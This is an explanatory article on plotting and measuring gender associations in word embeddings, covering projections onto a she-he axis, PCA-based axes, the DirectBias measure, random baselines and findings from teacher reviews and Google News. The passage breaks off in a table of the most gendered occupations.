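# Plotting gendered associations in word embeddings to find bias

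## What is a word embedding, and how can one be drawn on a page?

A word embedding is a table that gives every word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in text. Each list is called a word vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space that typically has 50 to 500 dimensions. Words with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions, so programs for search and other language tasks can use an embedding as a rough dictionary. Embeddings also capture patterns of word use that a dictionary would leave out. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in an embedding trained on Google News articles, *nurse* and *librarian* lie well toward *she*, while *captain* and *architect* lie toward *he*. Researchers plot such positions to see how writers associate jobs and traits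 with women and men, and which associations software built on the same text might repeat.

### How training produces the vectors

The idea dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with *ongchoi*. A reader who meets the word in sentences about garlic, rice and salty sauces, where *spinach* and *chard* also appear, will guess that it is a leafy green. A computer can do something similar by counting the words that appear within, say, four words of each occurrence of *cherry*. Over a large corpus (a body of text collected for study), this gives one count for every word in the vocabulary, and most of the counts are zero. Embedding methods compress these counts into a few hundred numbers.

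Word2vec, developed at Google in 2013, learns word vectors through a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two versions. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. In the common form of skip-gram, every word starts with random numbers. When the training program reaches *apricot* in "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", it pairs *apricot* with each real neighbour, such as *jam*, and for each real pair it also draws a few false neighbours at random, such as *aardvark*. For each pair, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products to get the dot product, written w · c. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) turns this into a probability that the pair is real. The program then shifts the numbers slightly to raise the probability for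 *apricot* and *jam* and lower it for *apricot* and *aardvark*. After it has worked through the corpus, the predictions are no longer needed, and the numbers are the embedding.

The vectors for *apricot* and *peach* can end up close together even if the two words never appear side by side, as long as training moves both toward *jam* and *ripe*. Because training starts from random vectors, two runs on the same text give somewhat different results. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend training several embeddings for studying a corpus, each on a resampled set of documents, and averaging the results.

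GloVe (Global Vectors), which Stanford released in 2014, works directly from the counts. The Stanford NLP Group explains the method with the words *ice* and *steam*, and lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the probabilities of finding four other words near each.

| Nearby word | Probability near *ice* | Probability near *steam* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 0.00019 | 0.000022 | 8.9 |
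| gas | 0.000066 | 0.00078 | 0.085 |
| water | 0.0030 | 0.0022 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 0.000017 | 0.000018 | 0.96 |

The ratio is the informative column. It is large for *solid*, small for *gas*, and close to 1 for words that do nothing to tell ice from steam. GloVe adjusts the vectors until the dot product of two words comes as near as possible to the logarithm of their probability of occurring together. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, subtraction now has a meaning:

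$$(\text{ice} - \text{steam}) \cdot \text{solid} \approx \log 8.9 \approx 2.2$$

Replacing *solid* with *fashion* gives a result of about zero. Likewise, the dot product of *woman* minus *man* with a third word's vector estimates how much more likely that word is to appear near *woman* than near *man*. This is the basis for treating gender as a direction in the space.

### Closeness and difference

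The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the vectors' lengths matters because frequent words tend to have longer count vectors and would otherwise seem similar to everything. Jurafsky and Martin give an example using Wikipedia counts of how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near other words. The counts are 442, 8 and 2 for *cherry*, 5, 1,683 and 1,670 for *digital*, and 5, 3,982 and 3,325 for *information*. The cosine of *digital* and *information* is 0.996, although *information* has about twice the counts for *data* and *computer*. The cosine of *cherry* and *information* is 0.018.

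Cosine gives a single number for a pair of words, which doesn't show how they differ. *Man* and *woman* are close because both describe people, but they are also opposites. The difference between their vectors represents this contrast. If the contrast is gender, then *king* minus *queen* and *brother* minus *sister* should give roughly the same vector. In a famous demonstration, subtracting *man* from *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector whose nearest word is *queen*.

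In that demonstration, Mikolov and colleagues discard the words of the question before they look for the nearest answer. Without this rule, the search usually returns one of them. The rule does little harm with *king* and *queen*, but it matters a good deal with occupations. A search for "man is to doctor as woman is to what" cannot return *doctor*, so the answer *nurse* is weaker evidence of a gendered association than it looks. Measuring where *doctor* itself lies between the male and female words avoids the problem. The differences between male and female words are also only roughly parallel in practice, partly because some of the words have other uses, as in "to *man* a station" or "to *grandfather* a regulation".

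### What simple counting gets wrong

One reason to use vectors is that counting phrases can get a corpus's gender associations backwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, and *female quarterback* is many times more frequent than *male quarterback*. By this count, nursing would be a more male occupation than playing quarterback.

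Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, describe reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Writers leave out what readers would assume anyway, so they would mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. In about a trillion words of web text, *murdered* occurs 2.8 million times and *breathed* 0.7 million times.

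In the Google News embedding, *nurse* nevertheless lies nearer to *female* than to *male*. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to second-order co-occurrence, in which two words share neighbours whether or not they occur together. (In first-order co-occurrence, they do occur together.) The phrase *male nurse* contributes only a little to the vector for *nurse*, and all the other sentences about nurses outweigh it.

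That explanation slightly overstates what the embedding adds. *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) used first-order counts from English Wikipedia to measure how strongly each occupation co-occurs with words such as *woman* and *girl*, compared with their male counterparts, and corrected for how common the words are. It then compared the scores with the share of women in each job. For 40 occupations in US Department of Labor figures, these weighted counts had a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order, and the best of the vector similarities had 0.60. For 96 occupations from census data, the counts did better, at 0.64 against 0.59. So counts can track the share of women about as well as vectors do. Counting *male nurse* is misleading because people write the phrase to point out an exception,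 whereas someone who writes that a nurse took off her gloves is not drawing attention to the nurse's sex.

Rekabsaz and colleagues also found a drawback to relying on shared neighbours. They broke down the similarity score for *nurse* to see which context words moved it most. *Midwife*, *matron* and *Filipina* pulled it toward the female side, and *enlisted*, *surgeon*, *sergeant* and *electrician* pulled it toward the male side. Several of these words relate to hospitals or the army, and they move the score for *nurse* because they have gendered associations of their own.

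### Two kinds of picture

A plot can't show 300 dimensions, so every plot of an embedding discards most of them. To make an axis plot, the analyst chooses a direction, most simply *she* minus *he*, and uses how far each word vector extends along it (its projection) as a coordinate. To make a map, an algorithm such as PCA or t-SNE uses the vectors themselves to arrange the words in two dimensions.

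Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, drew an early chart of the first type from about 14 million student reviews of professors. It ranks words by their cosine with *she* minus *he*, with *jerk* at one end and *ditzy* at the other. An axis plot can also have a second chosen direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted the he–she direction horizontally and used height to separate words that are gendered by definition from words that are not. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), a word2vec paper, includes an early map that uses PCA to flatten 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and their capitals. Jurafsky and Martin print a t-SNE map of words near *sweet*, including *honey*, *candy* and *chocolate*.

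The analyst decides what left and right mean on an axis plot before placing any word, whereas they have no meaning on a map. A reader of a map has to work out what the arrangement reflects from the words that appear close together. The arrangement may have nothing to do with gender.

### Gendered words, bias and harm

*Waitress* and *father* refer to one gender by definition, but *nurse* and *captain* do not. A lean toward *he* or *she* counts as a finding only for words like *nurse*. *Father* should lie toward *he*, and a plot full of such words will look strikingly gendered while showing only that the embedding reflects their definitions.

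Deciding which words are gender-specific takes judgement. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words such as *female*, *brother* and *wife*, went through the results by hand and kept 218 gender-specific words out of 26,377. They treated doubtful cases as neutral and called the choice partly subjective. Their list includes *beard*, though some women have beards, as well as *deer* and *lion*, but not *rabbi*. It also includes *chairman*, which Rekabsaz and colleagues count as a neutral occupation, so its position near *he* would be a finding in the second study but would only reflect the word's meaning in the first.

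In the usage of Bolukbasi and colleagues, unequal distances to *woman* and *man* suggest *bias* when a word is gender-neutral by definition. Closeness to a gendered word is not enough, since *nurse* is fairly close to both *woman* and *man* because all three refer to people. A plot can directly show only associations in text. A stereotype is a bias that many members of a group hold, so establishing one takes evidence from people. For that evidence, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked US crowd workers which occupations and word pairs reflect gender stereotypes.

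Harm also requires a person or group who is worse off. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish allocational harm, where a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly, from representational harm, where it demeans or ignores a social group. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of harm, in which a search engine uses an embedding to help rank the web pages of computer science students. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and the embedding has *John* closer to computing terms, the search engine ranks John's page higher. A plot of the embedding cannot show whether any real search engine does this, because that depends on how the search engine works.

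All of these methods assume two genders. Rekabsaz and colleagues acknowledge that treating gender as binary neglects its broader meaning, and say they do so for practical reasons. Schmidt, who defines the binary as one vector minus another, cautions that "gender" in this sense is not the real thing. The assumption also limits what a plot can show, because a word halfway along a line from *he* to *she* may have strong ties to both or to neither, and its position does not tell them apart. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists *nonbinary* among the words missing from the 2014 GloVe vectors for Wikipedia and newswire text, so an analyst using those vectors could not have plotted it.

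### Why researchers still use one vector per word

Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which each word has one vector, so *nurse* has the same vector whether it means a hospital job or feeding a baby. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence it appears in.

According to Carlson and colleagues, static vectors remain in use where computing power or data is scarce and where people want to interpret the result. Ease of interpretation matters most for studying gendered language. A static vector summarises every use of a word in one corpus, so researchers can use the embedding to measure that corpus. They can also train separate embeddings on text from successive decades and compare them. Jurafsky and Martin show in this way how the meaning of *broadcast* shifted from sowing seeds to transmitting signals. The same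 method can track how close *librarian* or *carpenter* is to women's and men's names across the twentieth century.

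## How is a word placed on a gender axis?

In an axis plot, each word's position is a single number, its projection onto a direction such as *she* minus *he*. Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with three, so a few invented three-number vectors are enough to show every step.

### The steps, worked by hand

Suppose training has produced the vectors in the second column of this table. The other columns follow from them.

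| Word | Vector from training | Length | Unit vector | Cosine with *she* | Cosine with *he* | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | (6, 3, 2) | 7 | (0.86, 0.43, 0.29) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| *he* | (2, 3, 6) | 7 | (0.29, 0.43, 0.86) | 0.67 | 1 | −0.40 |
| *nurse* | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| *captain* | (6, 18, 9) | 21 | (0.29, 0.86, 0.43) | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.10 |
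| *table* | (2, −1, 2) | 3 | (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |

The first step is to normalise the vectors, which means dividing each one by its length. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For *she*, this is √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. Each vector is now a unit vector, with length 1, so the vectors differ only in direction.

Next, the analyst subtracts *he* from *she*. The unit vectors give (0.57, 0, −0.57), which has a length of 0.81. Dividing by this length gives another unit vector, (0.71, 0, −0.71). This is the gender axis, written g. The last step is to take the dot product of each word's unit vector with g:

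$$\text{projection}(w) = w \cdot g, \qquad g = \frac{\text{she} - \text{he}}{|\text{she} - \text{he}|}$$

For *nurse*, this is 0.67 × 0.71 + 0.67 × 0 − 0.33 × 0.71 = 0.24. *Captain* is at −0.10 and *table* is at 0. Positive numbers mean female only because the analyst subtracted *he* from *she*. Subtracting *she* from *he* would flip every sign. *She* is at 0.40, so *nurse* is a little over halfway from zero to *she*.

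Without normalising, *captain* would score −2.12 and *nurse* 0.71, so *captain* would look three times as gendered simply because its vector is long. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) nevertheless argue against normalising before deleting the gender component from a finished embedding. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, they proved that this deletion is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. Their own measure of association, a plain inner product (dot product), also keeps the original lengths.

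For unit vectors, the projection is also a difference between two cosines:

$$w \cdot g = \frac{\cos(w, \text{she}) - \cos(w, \text{he})}{|\text{she} - \text{he}|}$$

A word therefore lies at zero when it is equally close to *she* and *he*, as *table* is. Some analysts leave out the division and report only the difference between the cosines, which for *nurse* is 0.19 instead of 0.24. The words stay in the same order, but numbers from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

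### One pair, an average or a principal component

The simplest axis uses a single seed pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations with *she* and *he* because both words are frequent and, unlike *man*, have few other senses. They also tested ten candidate pairs on words supplied by crowd workers. One list had 50 female and 50 male words that the workers considered gendered by definition, such as *waitress* and *menswear*. The researchers classified each word as female or male by which member of the pair was closer to it. This was correct for 92% of the words with *she* and *he* and 75% with *Mary* and *John*, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

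The second method uses several pairs of words. The analyst subtracts the mean of the male vectors from the mean of the female vectors and normalises the result. If each pair's difference consists of a shared gender part plus a part specific to that pair, averaging keeps the gender part and shrinks the rest. With ten pairs whose specific parts are unrelated, the unwanted part shrinks to about a third (1/√10). Averaging also keeps anything else that the pairs have in common.

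Rozado (2019), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, built axes in this way from groups of words such as *female*, *woman* and *women*, and found that results barely changed when he dropped a random quarter of the words. The words don't need to form pairs, and the groups can differ in size. *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Python library Responsibly, shows algebraically that a word's projection on the averaged axis equals, up to a constant factor, its mean cosine with the female words minus its mean cosine with the male words. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses the same difference to compare how close two sets of words lie to two sets of attribute words.

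The third method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied it to ten pairs:

- *she* and *he*
- *her* and *his*
- *woman* and *man*
- *Mary* and *John*
- *herself* and *himself*
- *daughter* and *son*
- *mother* and *father*
- *gal* and *guy*
- *girl* and *boy*
- *female* and *male*

If d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten difference vectors, the first principal component is the unit vector u that makes this sum as large as possible:

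$$(d_1 \cdot u)^2 + (d_2 \cdot u)^2 + \dots + (d_{10} \cdot u)^2$$

The averaged axis maximises the same sum without the squares. Because of the squaring, a pair twice as far apart counts four times as much in PCA, but only twice as much in the average. Squaring also removes the sign, so the component may point from female to male. The analyst has to check which end *she* is on and flip the axis if necessary.

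PCA also gives a rough test of whether the pairs share a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences, whereas with ten random vectors the share explained fell gradually from one component to the next. The first component's share can be lower in other embeddings, and *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) reports about 48%. The Responsibly library stops with an error if the first component explains less than half of the variance.

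Unlike the average, PCA depends on how the female and male words are paired. Pairing *she* with *father* and *mother* with *he* leaves both group means unchanged, but the differences within pairs now also contain the contrast between pronouns and nouns. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) shuffled the ten pairs this way in an embedding trained on *New York Times* articles from 2016, and no single component dominated any longer. A replication, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022), found *she* and *his* together at one end of the shuffled axis.

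Even on a well-built axis from ten word pairs, zero isn't midway between the members of each pair. On the axis of Bolukbasi and colleagues, *male* and *female* both have positive projections, though *female* has the larger one. They suggest that phrases such as *male nurse* may be responsible. So a word with a slightly positive projection on such an axis isn't necessarily closer to *female* than to *male*.

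### Why the centring has to happen within each pair

PCA software usually begins by subtracting the mean of all its inputs, which is sensible for studying how data points differ from one another. Here it is a mistake because the analyst wants to find what the differences between word vectors have in common, and subtracting the mean removes it.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number represents gender and the second represents some other contrast, such as formality. *She* minus *he* is (1, 0.2), and *woman* minus *man* is (1, −0.2). The mean of these differences is (1, 0), which is exactly the shared gender direction. Subtracting it from each difference leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). PCA then returns (0, 1), which is purely formality and explains 100% of the variance. A high share of explained variance therefore does not rule out this mistake.

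Centring each pair on its own midpoint solves this problem. From the midpoint of *she* and *he*, the vector to *she* is (0.5, 0.1) and the vector to *he* is (−0.5, −0.1). The other pair gives (0.5, −0.1) and (−0.5, 0.1). These four vectors average to zero, so they don't change when the software subtracts their mean. The first component is now (1, 0), the gender direction, and it explains 96% of the variance.

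The 2016 paper is confusing on this point. In one passage, Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they took the ten difference vectors and computed the principal components, and a reader who does that with standard software will delete the gender direction. The formula they give later for their algorithm is correct:

$$\mathbf{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{w \in D_i} \frac{(w - \mu_i)^{T}(w - \mu_i)}{|D_i|}$$

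Here D_i is the i-th pair, |D_i| is the number of words in it and μ_i is its mean, so the subtraction happens within the pair. The gender axis is the leading direction of the matrix C. The developers of Responsibly noticed the mismatch and call the passage a mistake in a code comment. The confusion continued with Kresin and colleagues, who write that they assume the differences have a mean of zero across pairs, which would be true only if the pairs shared no gender direction. Their formula for the matrix does not subtract a mean, so a program that follows it literally will still find the direction.

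### DirectBias: one number for a list of words

With an axis in hand, Bolukbasi and colleagues summarised how far a whole set of words departs from neutrality. They called the measure direct bias:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c$$

N is a set of words that ought to be gender-neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and g is the gender axis. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. When c is 1, the formula gives the words' average distance from zero. As c approaches 0, every word with any gender component counts as fully biased. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest this strict setting for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

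In the invented example of *nurse*, *captain* and *table*, DirectBias with c = 1 is (0.24 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.11. Bolukbasi and colleagues obtained 0.08 for 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, and Responsibly's documentation gives 0.073 for the same embedding. In a 2025 pilot study, the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tried DirectBias and other techniques on six common embeddings and concluded that no single technique fully captures bias.

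The formula drops the signs, so it can't show which way the words lean. A set of occupations that all lie at 0.08 toward *he* gets the same score as a set with half at 0.08 toward *he* and half at 0.08 toward *she*.

### Is 0.08 a lot?

Bolukbasi and colleagues took 0.08 as confirmation that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. But almost any direction gives a value above zero, because a word is rarely at exactly 90 degrees to an axis, so we need something to compare 0.08 with.

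The simplest comparison is with a direction chosen at random. If w is a fixed unit vector in 300 dimensions and g is a random one, we can rotate the coordinates so that w lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between w and g is then the first coordinate of g. The squares of g's 300 coordinates add up to 1, and since no direction is special, each square averages 1/300. So the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or about 0.058.

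The shape of the distribution is also known. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, proved that the angles between random vectors, suitably scaled, approach a normal distribution as the number of dimensions grows. They found the match already very close at five dimensions. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), which gives

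$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{300}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{300\pi}} \approx 0.046$$

The occupations' DirectBias of 0.08 is about 1.7 times this figure, but the comparison depends heavily on the number of dimensions. In 50 dimensions the random figure is 0.11, so 0.08 would be below it. In three dimensions it is 0.5, so the invented *nurse*, at 0.24, would not be unusual.

The calculation assumes that word vectors spread evenly in all directions, and real ones do not. They vary much more in some directions than in others, and an axis that runs from one word to another tends to lie along the directions in which words vary most. *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology* (2023) treats the general problem, in which the vectors may have any mean and any pattern of variation. A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the vectors centre on zero and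 their variances along 300 perpendicular directions are λ₁ to λ₃₀₀. The mean squared cosine between two random vectors is then roughly

$$\frac{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_{300}^2}{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_{300})^2}$$

If all 300 directions have equal variance, the average squared cosine is 1/300. If 30 of them have ten times the variance of the rest, it rises to about 1/99, and the average absolute cosine rises from 0.046 to 0.08. A typical axis between two random words would then give 0.08, even with no connection to gender.

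Occupation words also resemble one another, so an axis that happens to separate people from objects, for example, will shift nearly all of them in the same direction. Averaging over 327 occupations does not cancel this shift the way averaging over 327 unrelated words would.

A fairer baseline uses axes built from random pairs of words in the same embedding. The analyst builds each axis by the same method as the gender axis and calculates DirectBias for the same occupations. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how often an arbitrary axis scores at least as high as the gender axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues used random vectors to check their first principal component, but that check doesn't show whether a DirectBias of 0.08 is large.

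Antoniak and Mimno built an axis from random word pairs and ranked the vocabulary of their 100-dimensional *New York Times* embedding by cosine similarity to that axis.

| Axis | Words at one end | Words at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Ten gender pairs | *herself* (0.50), *ms* (0.49), *her* (0.49) | *his* (−0.42), *himself* (−0.39), *syndergaard* (−0.38) |
| Random pairs | *likelihood* (0.36), *eurozone* (0.34), *incentive* (0.34) | *danced* (−0.59), *garcia* (−0.45), *hood* (−0.42) |

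The largest value in the table, ignoring sign, is for *danced*, on an axis with no particular meaning. This is partly because the table shows only extremes. Among 10,000 evenly spread vectors in 100 dimensions, the highest cosine with any given axis would typically be about 0.37, so a cosine of 0.4 at the end of a ranked list is weak evidence by itself. The gender axis stands out because the words at its ends are recognisably gendered (Noah Syndergaard was a baseball pitcher). Van der Togt and colleagues likewise found gendered words on the gender axis and none on the random one.

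### What the scale of a plot does

A projection can run from −1 to 1, but few plots show that range. Responsibly's plotting function marks the horizontal axis only as far as the most extreme word, rounded to one decimal place. By default it shows the ten words nearest each end and colours the bars from red to blue. If the most extreme occupation is at 0.3, its bar reaches the edge of the plot, whereas on a scale from −1 to 1 it would cover less than a third of the distance from zero to the edge.

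Squaring a word's projection shows how much of its vector lies along the gender axis. The squares of a unit vector's components in perpendicular directions add up to 1, so a word at 0.3 has 9% of its squared length along the gender axis and 91% in other directions. A word at 0.08 has 0.6% along the gender axis.

Not every plot should run from −1 to 1. In 300 dimensions, a score of 0.3 is about five standard deviations from the average for a random direction, but on a full scale a word with that score would be hard to tell apart from the many words near zero. A plot is easier to judge if it also marks where *she* and *he* fall and shades the range of scores the same words get on axes built from random pairs. Showing the middle of the list also helps, because readers can't judge from the 20 most extreme words whether the other 300 occupations lean either way.

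### The 2016 plot with two axes

In the 2016 plot that separates neutral words from words gendered by definition, only the horizontal axis, from *he* to *she*, comes from a pair of seed words. For the vertical axis, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a program that fits a flat boundary between two labelled groups, to separate their 218 gender-specific words from the rest of the vocabulary. A word's height is its distance from this boundary, with neutral words above and gender-specific words below. This distance is a projection plus a constant, so the height is still a position along a single direction in the embedding.

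A word's lean to the left or right counts as a finding only if the word is in the upper half. The simplest form of debiasing would move all the words in the upper half onto the vertical line in the middle and leave those in the lower half spread out.

The boundary is somewhat uncertain, and a word close to it could easily belong on the other side. When Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the classifier on words held out of its training, it was about 95% accurate, with gender-specific and neutral words weighted equally. But only 0.8% of the words are gender-specific, so even a low error rate among the neutral words puts many of them on the wrong side. The classifier's F-score, which combines the share of flagged words that are truly gender-specific with the share of gender-specific words found, averaged 0.63 out of 1.

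### When two axes are not perpendicular

An analyst might plot words with gender on the horizontal axis and a contrast such as *unpleasant* to *pleasant* on the vertical axis, and find that words further toward *she* tend to be higher up. Some or all of that trend can come from the angle between the two axes in the embedding space.

Let a and b be unit vectors along the two axes, with an angle θ between them. One can split b into a part along a and a part along a third unit vector, p, perpendicular to a:

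$$b = \cos\theta \; a + \sin\theta \; p$$

A word's height on the plot is therefore

$$w \cdot b = \cos\theta \,(w \cdot a) + \sin\theta \,(w \cdot p)$$

The first term is a fixed fraction of the word's horizontal position. If the word vectors spread evenly in all directions, w · a and w · p are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the correlation between the two coordinates is cos θ. When θ is 60 degrees, the correlation is 0.5, which looks like a clear upward trend on a plot of several hundred words.

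The angle between the two axes can be informative, because it shows whether the embedding's direction from *unpleasant* to *pleasant* leans toward *she*. But this is one fact about two sets of seed words, and plotting several hundred words makes it look like several hundred separate observations.

*Parallax* (Molino, Wang and Zhang, 2019) presents a visualisation tool that can plot professions by their cosine with the average of *he* and *him* on one axis and with the average of *she* and *her* on the other. These pronouns appear in similar contexts, so their vectors point in similar directions and the axes are far from perpendicular. In the invented example the cosine of *she* and *he* is 0.67, so evenly spread words would show a correlation of 0.67 and lie roughly along the diagonal. A word's gender lean is its distance from that diagonal. Unlike a single axis from *he* to *she*, this plot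 separates words close to both sets of pronouns, which lie far up the diagonal, from words close to neither, which lie near the bottom.

When the two axes are meant to measure separate things, the analyst can remove the overlap by subtracting from b its component along a and normalising what is left:

$$b' = b - (a \cdot b)\, a$$

Molino and colleagues include this operation in their tool. The dot product of the invented gender axis (0.71, 0, −0.71) and a second axis (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.42. Subtracting 0.42 times the gender axis from the second axis leaves (0.3, 0.8, 0.3), which is perpendicular to the gender axis. This slightly changes the meaning of the vertical axis, which now measures pleasantness with the gendered part removed.

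Even perpendicular axes can produce a trend when the vectors spread unevenly. If the words in an embedding vary mostly along a line halfway between a and b, words that score high on one will tend to score high on the other. The analyst can estimate how much of a correlation comes from this uneven spread by plotting a large random sample of words on the same two axes and checking whether the occupations or adjectives show a stronger trend than the sample.

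## What have such plots shown about occupations and adjectives?

Student reviews of teachers suit this kind of analysis because most of their adjectives describe one person, and the pronouns show whether that person is a woman or a man. Schmidt's 2015 bar chart of such reviews includes every word whose cosine with *she* minus *he* is above 0.25 or below −0.25. If the 500-dimensional vectors were spread evenly, their cosines with a random axis would have a standard deviation of only about 0.045. Apart from pronouns and a few stray names, the words toward *he* include the insults *jerk* and *prick*, and those toward *she* include *ditzy*, *flighty*, *spunky*, *feminist* and *goddess*. The exact list would be hard to predict, but the insults fit an already familiar stereotype that bad male teachers are nasty and bad female teachers are silly.

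### Crossing gender with praise and blame

Schmidt then added a second axis, running from the average of *bad* and *worst* to the average of *good* and *best*, and built the gender axis from longer lists of words. The male list also contains *herself*, apparently by mistake, which makes the axis slightly lopsided. The product of a word's two scores is large only if at least one score is far from zero and the other is not too close to it. The grid's four panels separate positive and negative words that lean female or male, and each shows the 36 words with the largest products.

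Schmidt sorted each panel's words by the ratio of their two scores and arranged them in three columns of 12, so a word's position within its panel doesn't show its two projections the way it would in an ordinary axis plot. Every panel has 36 words by design, so the grid can't show whether praise goes more often to men or to women. *Exploring Word2Vec models*, a guide to Schmidt's wordVectors software, has code for a simpler plot that places evaluative words at their two projections.

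To compare how students describe men and women, Schmidt also searched for "gendered synonyms", words that mean much the same except that one leans male and the other female. The program deleted the *he*–*she* and *man*–*woman* directions from every vector, then looked for male-leaning and female-leaning words that had become each other's nearest match. It found 377 pairs, including these:

| Leans toward *he* | Leans toward *she* |
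|---|---|
| genius | goddess |
| arrogant | snobby |
| grumpy | crabby |
| humble | compassionate |
| charismatic | energetic |
| absentminded | scatterbrained |
| inappropriate | unprofessional |

Schmidt points out that being called a *genius* helps an academic's career more than being called a *goddess*. Some other pairs, such as *heap* and *piles*, are plainly noise. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different method. They searched the Google News embedding for nearby words whose difference is almost parallel to *she* minus *he*, and found comparable pairs, including *charming* and *affable*, *sassy* and *snappy*, and *petite* and *lanky*.

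Surprisingly, Schmidt found *wife* on the male side and *husband* on the female side, presumably because a teacher review that mentions a wife is usually about a man. So a word that refers to women by definition can lie toward *he*, depending on whom the text is about.

Schmidt also looked for gendered words with no good counterpart for the other gender. *Unbalanced*, *unprofessionally*, *invasive* and *unsafe* all lean female, and after the deletion all four have the same nearest match among male-leaning words, *inappropriate*. Schmidt concluded that students have a more elaborate vocabulary for criticising women as unprofessional. This claim was new and specific, but the evidence is thin. Schmidt admits to having no perfect way of finding unpaired words, and the same search also returned slang such as *lolz*.

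### A map where only the colour shows gender

Schmidt later used LargeVis, an algorithm whose output looks much like that of t-SNE, to make an interactive map of more than 100,000 words from the same review site. Readers can colour the words by their projection onto a bad-to-good or male-to-female axis.

With the first colouring, the left half of the main cluster is mostly praise and the right half mostly blame, although LargeVis had no information about which words were good or bad. With the second, male and female words are fairly evenly mixed across the map. Without colour, the map shows no sign of gender, even though most of the words lean male or female. The layout reflects overall similarity of use, in which gender plays a small part. It also reflects differences unrelated to teaching, such as the student spellings *skool*, *talkin* and *anythin*, which form a tight cluster.

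The even mixture is useful because words with similar meanings sit together and the colour shows which way each one leans. Schmidt already knew that students call men *funny* more often than women. On the map, *goofy*, *corny* and *comedian* lean male too, so the pattern isn't limited to one word. In praise, students more often call men *brilliant* and women *caring*. When they describe disorganised teaching, they more often say that men *ramble* and *mumble* and that women are *scatterbrained* or *flighty*. Schmidt suggests that students criticise men for what they do and women for what they are, but concedes that this is hard to state precisely. The suggestion comes from reading one region of the map, so it's better treated as a hypothesis than as a result.

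The neighbours of *children* on the map, such as *toddlers* and *kindergarteners*, showed that students were using the word to complain about professors who treat them like children. Schmidt had assumed that they were complaining about professors who talk about their own kids. In a cluster of mathematical terms, every word leans male except *fractions*, which suggests to Schmidt that women teach most remedial courses.

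*Humble* leans male, probably because students judge men on a scale from arrogant to humble and women on one from cold to caring, in Schmidt's view. Schmidt argues that the words don't simply record how men and women teach, because it is hard to imagine male teachers so humble that students feel obliged to mention it. The reporting bias Gordon and Van Durme described would have a similar effect, since reviewers tend to mention humility when they did not expect it.

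The most unexpected result is that words for physical attractiveness show little overall gender difference, apart from obvious pairs such as *handsome* and *beautiful*. Schmidt thought there might even be slightly more talk of men's clothes than of women's, though visitors' searches on his earlier site suggested that people expected the opposite. The review site invited students to give attractive teachers a chili pepper, which may have prompted comments about both sexes. Schmidt adds that the tone of the comments may still differ, which an even mixture of colours doesn't show.

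### The most gendered occupations in Google News

Bolukbasi and colleagues also listed the occupations at either end of their *she*–*he* axis in the Google News embedding. After they set aside words such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling gives the gender away, these were the most extreme:

| End of the axis | Occupations, most extreme first |
|---|---|
| *she* | homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite, hairdresser, nanny, bookkeeper, stylist, housekeeper, interior designer, guidance counselor |
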